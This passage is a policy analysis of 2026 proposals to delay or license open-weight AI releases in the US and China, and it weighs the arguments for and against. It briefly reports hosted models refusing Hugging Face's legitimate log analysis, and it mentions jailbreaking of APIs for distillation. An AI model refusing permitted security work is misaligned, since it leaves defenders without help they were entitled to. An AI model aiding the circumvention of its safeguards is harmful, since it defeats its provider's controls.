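The most developed federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. It would require safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports, and would create an emergency power to shut systems down. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi, who said he hadn't studied the whole bill, wrote that its full licensing scheme applies only to companies with very large revenue and AI spending. By that description, the scheme might reach Amazon and Meta, but probably not a start-up that publishes weights. He mentions an early analysis that concluded that the bill wouldn't kill open source, but that the regulator could change the thresholds.

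Trahan has been rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. According to Politico, as cited by Lau and colleagues, the new version would override only state laws that are less strict, widen incident reporting, and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. It too will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

None of these federal measures sets a waiting period for open weights. The June order only invites developers to take part, and neither the reported contents of the FRONTIER Act nor the reported changes include a waiting period. The emergency power would come too late for a model whose weights people had already downloaded. China, by contrast, has drafted licences for advanced weights.

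### Published weights and export rules

American export law is not an easy way to impose a wait, because it generally excludes information that anyone can obtain, and published weights have been treated as such information. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that lawyers have discussed an explicit exemption since January 2025, the month the AI Diffusion Rule was issued.

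Under an export rule that exempts published weights, a company would need a licence to send its weights to one laboratory in a restricted country but could post them on the internet for everybody without one. To create a waiting period, the Commerce Department would have to end the exemption for models above some capability threshold and treat the first upload as an export.

NTIA thought that existing export law might allow a waiting period but didn't examine the question in detail. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The obvious chokepoint for a waiting period is just before publication, because afterward officials could act only against the companies that host and distribute the weights.

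### Whether publishing weights is speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before publishing, known as prior restraints. A licence to publish weights would be a prior restraint if weights count as speech, but whether they do is unsettled.

The strongest support for treating model weights as speech comes from earlier cases about software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a dispute about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The Abundance Institute, which favours open models, argued in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) to NTIA that the amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication of such models. An essay in Lawfare goes further, arguing that language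 models are a form of "pure speech" because they are models of human expression. If courts accepted that argument, they would apply strict scrutiny, under which a law survives only if it serves a compelling purpose and restricts no more speech than necessary.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, rejects the comparison of weights with source code because people write and read code to communicate with each other, whereas weights work mainly as instructions to a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Rozenshtein's distinction seems sound, since nobody can learn what a developer thinks by reading 1.56 terabytes of numbers.

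But a court could still protect the weights for what people do with them. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that Americans have a right to receive a model's outputs, whatever their source, and that a company's choices about training data and safeguards are editorial decisions. If a court accepted this, holding back weights would restrict what people can read and what developers can express. A waiting period would still be easier to defend than a ban because it is temporary and, if the developer hosts the model in the meantime, people can still get its answers.

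Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, suggests building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme, whether or not weights count as speech. The Supreme Court described the usual protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor must decide within a short fixed time, go to court to make a refusal final, and prove its case there, and the court must rule quickly.

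Protections like these would favour a wait that ends on a set date unless the government acts, as in OpenAI's proposal. But publication can't be reversed, which is a reason to keep the weights private until someone has shown them to be safe. A compromise might give officials a fixed period, perhaps 60 or 90 days, and let them extend it only by persuading a judge that a particular model has a particular dangerous ability. That would require test methods, which Khan says don't yet exist for some risks. The government could probably prove its case for hacking, because evaluators can watch a model break into a system.

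### A wait with a promised end

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026) proposes a waiting period that developers would accept by agreement. Laboratories would get the antitrust exemption they want, so that they can cooperate on safety and against distillation. In return, they would publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, but only after each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

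The institute's main aim is to compete with China. It argues that developers build on Chinese models partly because American releases are infrequent and unpredictable. The leading laboratories don't publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. A schedule would also help defenders, who would know roughly when a given ability was due to become public.

The effect on the delay depends on how far behind the schedule runs. Let *F* be the number of months that the quickest other developer takes to catch up with a closed model and publish its weights, and let *L* be the number of months after which the American laboratory has promised to publish its own. The delay is then whichever is smaller:

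*D* = min(*F*, *L*)

If *F* is four months and *L* is six, Chinese laboratories still publish first and the promise changes nothing. If cooperation against distillation pushed *F* up to eight months, the delay would grow only to six, because the American weights would come out then. The promise would limit the delay to *L* whatever the other measures achieved, unless the model failed its evaluation. Someone worried mainly about China might easily accept that limit, but someone worried about misuse would want a long schedule and a strict evaluator. A long schedule would defeat the institute's purpose, because the models have to be good enough to compete with the Chinese ones.

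It's also uncertain whether the laboratories would accept the trade. Legal doubt seems to limit their cooperation. Lawfare notes that when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already on sale, possibly because they feared that sharing unreleased ones would attract regulators. But courts would probably already allow a narrow exchange of details about fraudulent accounts, which is the cooperation they most need against distillation. Publishing capable weights every few months is a lot to give up for legal certainty about other kinds of cooperation, and a laboratory that didn't claim the exemption wouldn't have to publish anything.

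## China's draft licensing of advanced model weights

Most of the laboratories that publish the strongest open weights are in China, so the Chinese government could impose a waiting period on them more directly than the US government can. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed requiring licences to export the core technology of the most advanced AI models, including their weights. But they also proposed granting these licences automatically for open-source releases, so the effect on the delay depends mostly on how automatic approval is in practice.

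In *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the commerce and science ministries propose adding 40 technologies to an export catalogue that China has revised regularly since 2001. Exporters may not send prohibited technologies abroad and need a licence for restricted ones. Of the 40 additions, 23 concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) counts six bans and 17 licence requirements among the AI entries.

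### Which models would need a licence

The entry on large models covers their weights, important versions saved during training, source code, architecture design, and methods for training and running them more efficiently. A model falls under it by meeting any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP;
- it has at least two trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights;
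- it ranks in the world's top ten at the time of export.

No Chinese model released by 20 October met the first test, according to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. The largest known Chinese training runs reached about a fifth of the threshold. If the largest runs doubled in size every year, they would cross it in a little over two years. President Biden used the same threshold in his 2023 executive order on AI.

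The second test would cover four models: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and was the largest open model in the world when it came out in July, People's Daily Online reported. DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.ai all have models above or near one trillion parameters, and ChinaTalk expects their next releases to pass two trillion. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models of 5 to 10 trillion.

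ChinaTalk argues that parameter count is a better guide than training compute for Chinese models, because many use mixture-of-experts designs, which take less compute to train than their size suggests. But a threshold of two trillion parameters would have missed GLM-5.3, despite its skill at hacking, because Z.ai had no model above that size.

The top-ten test might have applied to it. A model can qualify by its ranking in overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency or "others", and the ministries didn't say whose rankings count. ChinaTalk points out that rankings often disagree and that a weaker model could qualify because many people use it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model on Artificial Analysis's index in late November, is an obvious candidate to qualify, though most of the leading Western laboratories had models above it. A developer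 could have trouble telling whether its model would need a licence, since that depends on what competitors have released by the day of export.

### The condition about "important data"

News reports differ on whether a model must also have been trained on sensitive Chinese data. According to Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the licence requirement would apply only to models that were both trained on "important data" and either had two trillion parameters or ranked in the top ten. Chinese regulators define important data broadly as information whose leak might endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. If Bloomberg is right, a laboratory could avoid the licence by keeping such data out of training.

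Two law firms, Jincheng Tongda & Neal and the American firm Akin, read the draft differently in Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). They treat important data as a separate ground for requiring a licence, so a small model trained on important data could need one, as could a huge model trained only on public web pages. Models trained on "core data", a more sensitive category, could not leave China at all.

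The lawyers' reading is probably right, because the exceptions fit it better. A developer could use important data without a licence if the data was lawfully public, or if all four of these conditions held: the data made up no more than 0.1% of the training set, it didn't substantially improve research in the relevant field, it didn't reappear in the model's answers, and the developer took the necessary security measures. Jincheng Tongda & Neal note that these exceptions apply only to the important-data entry, so a model that met one of the other three tests would still need a licence.

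### Registration since 16 October

The licence requirements are only proposals, but one duty began on the day of the announcement. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, a company must register with the commerce ministry before it exports any of the 40 technologies, including through deals it had started but not finished. Four situations require registration:

1. transferring ownership of the technology abroad;
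2. authorising someone abroad to use it;
3. letting a foreign person or company become the owner or controller of the technology's owner;
4. any other case that the ministry specifies.

The company has to report who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at roughly what price, and decide for itself whether its technology is on the list. Registration is not a licence, and the announcement describes no step at which officials approve the export. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with an interim register, and thinks Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license.

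Publishing weights may count as the second situation, since an open licence lets people abroad use Chinese technology. Jincheng Tongda & Neal list licensing model weights as an example. The form includes a question about who the recipient is, and an open release has no particular recipient. But the form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing. Akin considers the duty's scope unsettled. Even if the duty covers open releases, filling in a form would add little to the delay.

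### Whether the rule would delay releases or only record them

Under the proposed exemptions, the rules for an advanced model would depend on how people abroad get it. The table draws on the announcement and the commerce ministry's answers to reporters, which the Chinese technology site ITHome reprinted in full.

| How a restricted model reaches people abroad | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or other hosted service | Outside the rule |
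| Lightweight version on a user's own device | Outside the rule |
| Weights that are already public | Outside the rule |
| Open-source release | Automatic licence |
| Deployment on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
| Weights given privately to a foreign customer or cloud provider | Ordinary licence |

The ministry said automatic licences would essentially let exports go ahead as soon as the company reported them. If so, the rule would add almost nothing to holding time and would only give Beijing a list of releases. If officials could pause an application to ask questions, test the model or attach conditions, the rule would impose a waiting period with no fixed length. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Alex Colville, who studies Chinese AI at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, said it was unclear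 what the ministry's promise meant in practice.

Colville also said that the new requirements could delay or prevent partnerships with global cloud companies. Such partnerships would matter most for models whose weights stay private, because a cloud company such as Amazon can download published weights like anyone else.

Automatic licences would be available only for restricted technologies, and the draft would ban some hacking tools. One ban covers AI that generates malicious code and alters it to avoid detection, if it meets certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI that helps find software flaws would need a licence. It isn't clear whether a general-purpose model that can write complete attacks would count as banned technology. If it did, its developer couldn't lawfully publish it, and the draft would hold back the ability that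 worries defenders most. GLM-5.3 would be exempt either way, because Z.ai had already published it and the exemption for public technology covers every AI entry, including the bans.

### How developers might respond

ChinaTalk notes that the exemption for public technology gives laboratories a reason to publish very large models before the final catalogue appears. Rushed releases would temporarily shorten the delay that a licensing rule would usually lengthen.

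A laboratory could also design its next model to stay under two trillion parameters. Kimi K3 would have needed over a quarter fewer parameters to do so. The top-ten test limits the value of this approach, since laboratories want their models to rank well and a smaller model that did would still need a licence.

The simplest response for Chinese laboratories is to sell API access and keep the weights private, because the draft does not restrict API use. They already have a commercial reason to do this, but open models have brought them users around the world. The draft would give them little extra reason to close their models if licences were truly automatic, but slow or uncertain licensing could persuade a company that was already undecided.

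Moving the company abroad probably wouldn't get around the rules. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, but Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. In ChinaTalk's view, the requirement to register changes of control writes that outcome into export rules.

### Why Beijing might want this

The commerce ministry's first stated reason is safety. It said that AI able to write and alter malicious code could threaten national security if non-state groups or malicious organisations obtained it, and that controls would help keep AI under human control. It also said that it wanted to encourage open-source development and was not targeting any country. Discussions had begun months earlier. Reuters reported in July that officials had discussed with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to restrict foreign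 access to China's most advanced models, some of them unreleased, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story.

Some outsiders think the aim is to protect valuable technology. ChinaTalk classes the entry on large models as mainly about intellectual property and the entries on hacking and training data as mainly about state security, though it adds that Xi Jinping treats the two concerns as connected. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also spoke of preventing core technology from leaving the country.

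Others see the draft as a source of bargaining power. A commentary in the Hong Kong outlet HK01 welcomed it as giving China leverage of its own against American chip controls. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules* (2026) argues that regulators are looking for new sources of leverage while other countries try to reduce their dependence on Chinese rare earths. The Chinese ministries announced controls on tunnel-boring machines and dredgers the same month. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is not cutting off its open models for now but is making clear that it could.

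Each of these readings fits part of the draft. The bans on hacking tools fit the safety explanation, but the top-ten test has little to do with danger, since one of the world's most used models can still be harmless. Automatic licences for open-source releases are hard to explain as protection of intellectual property, because publishing weights gives them to everybody. They make more sense if Beijing wants a licensing system it can tighten later. Beijing would have less leverage than it has with rare earths, because factories need new shipments of rare earths every month, while someone who has downloaded a model can keep using it. Beijing could threaten only to withhold future models.

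The differences between these motives would matter if officials began to refuse licences. A government worried about misuse would hold back models that are good at hacking or biology, while one seeking leverage might hold back whichever model foreign businesses wanted most, or release it to friendly countries first. The ministry has already promised members of the World AI Cooperation Organization easier exports for building their AI capacity.

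### Since the consultation closed

The consultation ended on 15 November. Beijing doesn't seem to have published the comments or a final catalogue by early December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still described the changes as a proposal, although law firms sometimes post such articles weeks after writing them.

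Companies have changed some of their releases in the meantime. Bloomberg reported on 17 November that Alibaba had unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, that Tencent had reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and that Moonshot had done something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*).

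The draft may not have caused any of this. Alibaba also had a commercial reason to withhold its weights, and Meta, which faced no such rule, withheld the weights of Muse Spark. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights only 19 days after the announcement, so it had probably started work on the cyber changes earlier. The ministry says it consulted the main companies before publishing the draft, so some of them may have known about it in advance. The companies also had other reasons to be careful. In October, the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries, and in early November China's economic planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers.

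Reducing a model's hacking ability lengthens the delay before that ability reaches open-weight models, even if the developer publishes the weights on schedule. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that keeping attack material out of training was a good balance of cost and effectiveness but couldn't remove all the risk. Anyone with the weights can try to train the missing skills back in. Outside testers could make these changes easier to judge by comparing the models' hacking skills with those of their predecessors.

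Developers have continued to publish smaller models. In late November, China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview was available for download on Hugging Face, according to unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (2026). It has 285 billion parameters, about a seventh of the proposed limit, so its release is weak evidence of how officials would treat a model that needed a licence. A better test will come when a laboratory tries to publish the weights of a model with more than two trillion parameters after the final catalogue takes effect.

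## The case against: what open-source advocates say

China proposes to grant licences for open-source releases automatically. Most open-source advocates in the United States don't want their government to license or delay such releases at all. These advocates include academic researchers, people who distrust state control of technology, and companies that make, host or use open-weight models.

### The letter of 24 July

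Eight days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a group of companies and foundations signed an open letter, which Nvidia put online as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories compare open weights with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet although many people in the 1980s thought software needed a company in control. They argue that start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on a strong open-weight model without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. They also argue that rival companies can host the same model, which makes them compete, and that customers can keep their data and adapted models to themselves without depending on one provider.

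The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of published weights and altered copies are hard to trace. But they reject prohibition, arguing that attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that relying on a few closed models creates a few points of failure, since a closed model can be breached, be misused or go wrong in ways that outsiders can't see.

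In their letter, open-source advocates ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The word "premature" leaves room for restrictions later, and the letter doesn't mention waiting periods, chip exports or China.

The signatories ask officials not to confuse distillation, a common technique, with misappropriation. They want "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to deal with unlawful extraction from closed models, not sweeping limits on distillation itself. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, found this the only surprising part of the letter.

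The letter initially had 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla, Palantir and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign at first, and The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that they would gain most from a crackdown. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) reported that Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories by 3 August. Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

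OpenAI's signature suggests that the letter commits its signatories to little. Two days before the letter came out, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI said it supported openness within a national framework, but didn't explain how that would work. A company could sign the letter and still favour mandatory tests or a delay for the most capable models. The number of signatures is therefore good evidence of opposition to a ban but weak evidence of signatories' views on milder measures.

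### What people would lose

The advocates' best example is the attack on Hugging Face in July. The company wanted a model to analyse more than 17,000 logs of the attacker's actions, which included real attack commands. The hosted models it tried first blocked the analysis because their safeguards couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so neither the attacker's data nor the credentials it referred to left the company. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said, "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*).

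A closed provider could vet investigators in advance and relax the safeguards that obstruct them. The need to share logs is harder to remove, because Hugging Face would still have had to send them to someone else's servers.

GLM-5.2's weights had been public for only about a month. Under a 90-day delay, Hugging Face would have had to use an older open model. That might have been good enough, since reading logs probably takes less skill than breaking into a network. The episode is therefore a strong argument against banning open weights but a weaker one against delaying their release. The same is true of much of the letter. For example, a hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own servers can use any good open model, including last year's.

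Nathan Lambert argues in *6 months to live for open models* (2026) that later publication matters more to hosting and fine-tuning companies, whose products have to keep improving. In *The distillation panic*, published in Interconnects, he expects that if the United States cut off Chinese open models entirely, replacements would take at least six months to build and win users. By then many researchers would have moved to closed platforms or other subjects. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because researchers can modify and study open weights more freely than closed models.

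Some defenders also have no other way to get a capable model. The programmer antirez argues that volunteers who maintain open-source software will miss bugs they could have found if they aren't in a cyber programme, while sufficiently motivated attackers will get access to frontier models or train open ones for the purpose. This is a good objection to small defender-first windows, because Anthropic's selected partners for Mythos Preview, for example, can't check every piece of software that other people depend on.

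Rules written for dangerous models can also affect harmless ones. Lambert fears legal uncertainty and paperwork that small open-source contributors couldn't cope with, though he doesn't expect any bill to ban open models outright. The White House considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site that summarised an Axios report. As described, the order would have treated a company hosting a translation model like one hosting a model that can write software attacks. Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped it, along with several other plans.

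The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that restricting open models is now a greater danger than the models themselves, because of "the consequences for innovation and liberty". It also argues that open models help prevent a top-down system in which a government could interfere with people's access to information. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that fear of open-source AI cedes competitive ground to China.

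### Which measures advocates would accept

Advocates mostly agree that providers may act against fraud. Lambert wrote that some Chinese laboratories were hacking or jailbreaking APIs and that "stopping this is important" for keeping the American lead. He wants people to call this conduct jailbreaking or abuse, so that it doesn't damage the reputation of ordinary distillation.

Punishing distillation itself would affect American open models too. According to Lambert, Nvidia's Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models, and the Olmo models from a mix of open and closed models. Elon Musk said in court that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's technology. Lambert would leave enforcement to the labs for now. Sokhansanj wants policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes to the threat before they put new restrictions into law.

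Chip controls don't stop anyone from publishing weights, so an advocate of open models could accept them without contradiction. Lambert acknowledges the trade-off between a short-term lead and a stronger rival later, but he doesn't endorse them. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive and the letter's most prominent promoter, said America should not restrict China's access to American chips, according to Engadget's *Jensen Huang is out as NVIDIA CEO*. He had a commercial reason to say so. In *Open-source AI without Jensen*, Lambert (2026) called Huang's resignation on 12 November a major setback for American open models, because Huang had been willing to use his influence to protect them.

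Open-source advocates disagree more about tests and delays before publication. Reflection AI, an American open-weight developer that signed the letter, argued at a meeting in June that the government should exempt open models from its review based on their capabilities, which seems to accept review for the strongest ones. Thinking Machines proposes to release its own weights in stages, although it joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched to promote open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities".

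Lambert opposes a ban or an indefinite delay. In July, he expected any such measure to apply to open models well above the level of GLM-5.2. He also thought officials would raise the threshold more slowly for open models than for closed ones, partly because closed-model companies lobby more effectively. He thinks only a global agreement could put a ceiling on open models.

### Do the measures protect the companies that propose them?

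Regulatory capture occurs when rules come to serve the companies they regulate. David Sacks wrote that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". Lambert called Anthropic's campaign against distillation "the definition of regulatory capture", because Anthropic would gain a great deal from a government ban on the models of the Chinese companies it accuses.

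The closed laboratories do have a motive to want open models restricted. Open models push down the price of AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public. An unnamed source told Axios that leading laboratories or their allies proposed banning open-source models to the administration every three to five months, according to PPC Land. The report doesn't identify the laboratories, and Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban.

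In Anthropic's statement of 27 July, Amodei answered the charge about motive. He denied wanting protection from competition, supported the letter's remedy for distillation, and said that mandatory tests should exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. But two of his three requests, on chips and on distillation, would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors whether or not they made anyone safer, while the third would also bind Anthropic.

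Lambert also argues that if Anthropic's models are as dangerous as it says, it should be able to secure its own API instead of asking the government for help. In a footnote to his statement, Amodei replied that Anthropic can often identify distillers only after they have extracted a lot, and that their fake accounts keep changing. Anthropic estimates that its newer defences cut extraction by 90 to 99%, which suggests that the company could have done more by itself, but also that some distillation would continue.

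The companies on the other side have interests too. Nvidia benefits from every additional model that needs its chips, and Axios observed that a company's business model can help predict its position. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) complains that self-interest on all sides has taken over the discussion.

The charge of regulatory capture is most useful for judging the details of a rule, such as the clause in House bill 8283 that counts a breach of a provider's terms as an attack. A rule limited to fraud would give closed-model companies much less power over their foreign competitors.

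### Can anyone certify an open model?

In September, Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" proposed requiring certification of certain alignment properties once a model reaches a certain level of capability. The Spanish technology site Xataka, drawing on an analysis in VentureBeat, argues that a closed laboratory could comply because it controls every copy of its model, but an open-weight developer couldn't because anyone could remove the safeguards after publication. Xataka adds that Mistral would have to obey rules written by its American competitors. It compares the plan to California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed over its effect on small developers and open source.

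The best reply is to test the model without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. An open-weight developer could comply as long as its model stayed below the danger threshold. The test would still be stricter for open models, since a closed model could pass with its safeguards in place, but that is because the closed model's provider keeps control of it. Amodei thinks new training methods might make open weights safer.

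But if capabilities keep rising, every frontier model might eventually fail such a test. The requirement would then amount to a ban on publishing frontier weights unless defences improved. This would matter most to people who want open models at the frontier, and much less to the hospital using last year's model.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* takes a middle position. It argues that open weights are probably unsustainable in the long run, but that there is no need to spend political effort on banning them now. If closed models are safe and open ones prove dangerous, the roughly six-month lag should give people time to prepare.

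### Closed models in recent incidents

The models that broke into Hugging Face were closed OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one, according to Sherman's *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (2026). Andrew Ng, who teaches and writes about AI, concludes in *When guardrails go wrong* that safeguards blocked the defence, though he accepts that models should refuse clearly criminal requests. Lambert adds that people got unauthorised access to Mythos while Anthropic was limiting it to a small group, which undermines the assumption that an API is safe.

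These incidents show that keeping a model closed doesn't make it safe, but not that publishing its weights would make it safer. The most capable models can do the most damage, and most of them are currently closed, so a comparison of incidents can't separate the effect of openness from that of capability. It would be more useful to compare the same model with private and with public weights. If OpenAI had published the weights of the models that attacked Hugging Face, other people could have repeated the attack elsewhere, and OpenAI couldn't have stopped them.

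Open models have also caused serious harm. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, AI safety researcher Stephen Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation as saying that offenders prefer open models for generating sexual images of children. They can run the models on their own devices, with little chance of moderation or detection.

### Measuring risk against what is already available

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that the right measure is marginal risk, meaning the harm that publishing a model adds to what people could already do. If *H₀* is the harm attackers would do with existing tools, such as web searches and older models, and *H₁* is the harm they would do with the new weights as well, the marginal risk is

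*M* = *H₁* − *H₀*

If criminals would cause 100 units of harm a year without the new model and 110 with it, a delay could prevent at most 10. The test of whether a delay is worth it should therefore use *M*, the added harm, instead of *H*, the harm the model would do. Kapoor and his colleagues thought the research available in 2024 was too thin to measure the marginal risk of several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

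The marginal risk of a new open model isn't always small. AISI found that two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen. The first open model to match them would add more risk than an ordinary release.

On 30 October, Lambert judged that GLM-5.3 had reached that level. More than a month after its release, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more security incidents but no sudden catastrophe. He admitted he was nervous about this view. That month had brought a burst of serious vulnerability disclosures, and Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from a visitor using Firefox. Two weeks later he wrote that a major hack driven by a popular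 Chinese open-weight model was "a matter of when, not if".

His evidence can't show what would have happened in April, because GLM-5.3 came out about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In that time, Anthropic's partners found thousands of serious flaws and could start patching them, so the delay may explain part of the calm.

Marginal risk also has a weakness as a rule for deciding on releases, because every published model becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Ten models that each add 10 units of harm would all look acceptable, though together they would add 100. DeepSeek's release tiers, which compare a new model with its competitors, have this problem. A regulator could avoid it by comparing every model with the tools available on a fixed date, but might then hold back a model that added nothing to what people could already download.

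### Which disagreements are about facts

Amodei agreed with much of the letter but disputed two of its empirical claims about safety. He doesn't think open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

Amodei wants models tested before release, but tests can show what a model can do, not who will use it first or best. Lambert expects most companies to adopt open models faster than attackers, who usually have fewer resources. Checking that would require data on how quickly companies patch their software and what tools criminals use. How much risk a release adds and how much distillation contributes are also factual questions, but there is little evidence on either.

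People could agree on these facts and still disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. The letter's signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which would in effect let developers publish weights until someone shows harm. MIRI would have developers keep weights private until they are confident the models are safe. The first rule risks preventable harm, and the second denies useful models to people who would have used them harmlessly.

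Advocates also disagree with supporters of delay about how much independence is worth. Delangue values being able to work without anyone's permission, and the Cato Institute doesn't want the government to favour one kind of model. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* also objects to "ever-tighter restrictions on access". Some people would accept more hacking to avoid depending on a few companies or on officials, while others would accept that dependence to reduce a small risk of a pandemic.

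## Whom a longer delay holds back

Lambert and Amodei disagree about whether open models help defenders or attackers more. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, approaches this dispute by asking how long each group would need to get an equally useful model another way. A developer that withholds its weights delays only people with no other route. If attackers have better routes than defenders, withholding slows the defenders more.

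### Three groups and their waiting times

Commey divides attackers into sophisticated adversaries and opportunists. Sophisticated adversaries are state agencies, organised criminals and well-funded competitors, who can build a comparable model, steal or distil one, buy access through a reseller, or download a foreign release. Opportunists have few resources and misuse a model mainly when it is easy to get. The third group is the defenders, the many separate organisations and volunteers who would use the model to protect software.

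Without the weights, adversaries and defenders each wait a random time for an adequate substitute. Commey assumes that these times follow an exponential distribution, so a group that is still waiting has the same chance of getting a substitute in the next month however long it has already waited. If the rate is λ a year, the chance of still waiting after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*), and the average wait is 1/λ years.

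The baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so the average waits are 1.05 and 1.43 years. Restriction therefore favours the adversaries, who get the capability about four and a half months earlier on average, though defenders would still get it first about 42% of the time.

Publishing the weights immediately would end the wait for everyone. What it adds for each group depends on how likely the group was to have a substitute anyway. At time *t* that chance is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), so release adds *q* × e^(−λ*t*), where *q* is how useful the model is to the group. If the model is equally useful to all three (*q* = 1), the gains after one year are:

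| Group | Rate per year | Average wait | Capability that release adds at one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 0.50 |
| Opportunists | Close to 0 | Very long | Nearly 1 |

Defenders gain more from release than sophisticated adversaries do, but opportunists gain the most. Suppose a unit of capability does as much good in defenders' hands as it does harm in sophisticated adversaries' hands. Without counting opportunists, release then has a net benefit of 0.11. But opportunists gain almost a full unit, so release does more harm than good if a unit does more than about a ninth as much harm in their hands as in sophisticated adversaries' hands. So there can be a case for delay even if it doesn't slow hostile states much, provided that enough amateurs would do damage with the model.

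The result also depends on the assumption that the model is equally useful to sophisticated adversaries and defenders. With these rates, release adds more to the adversaries if the model is more than 1.28 times as useful to them as to defenders, which seems more plausible in biology than in software.

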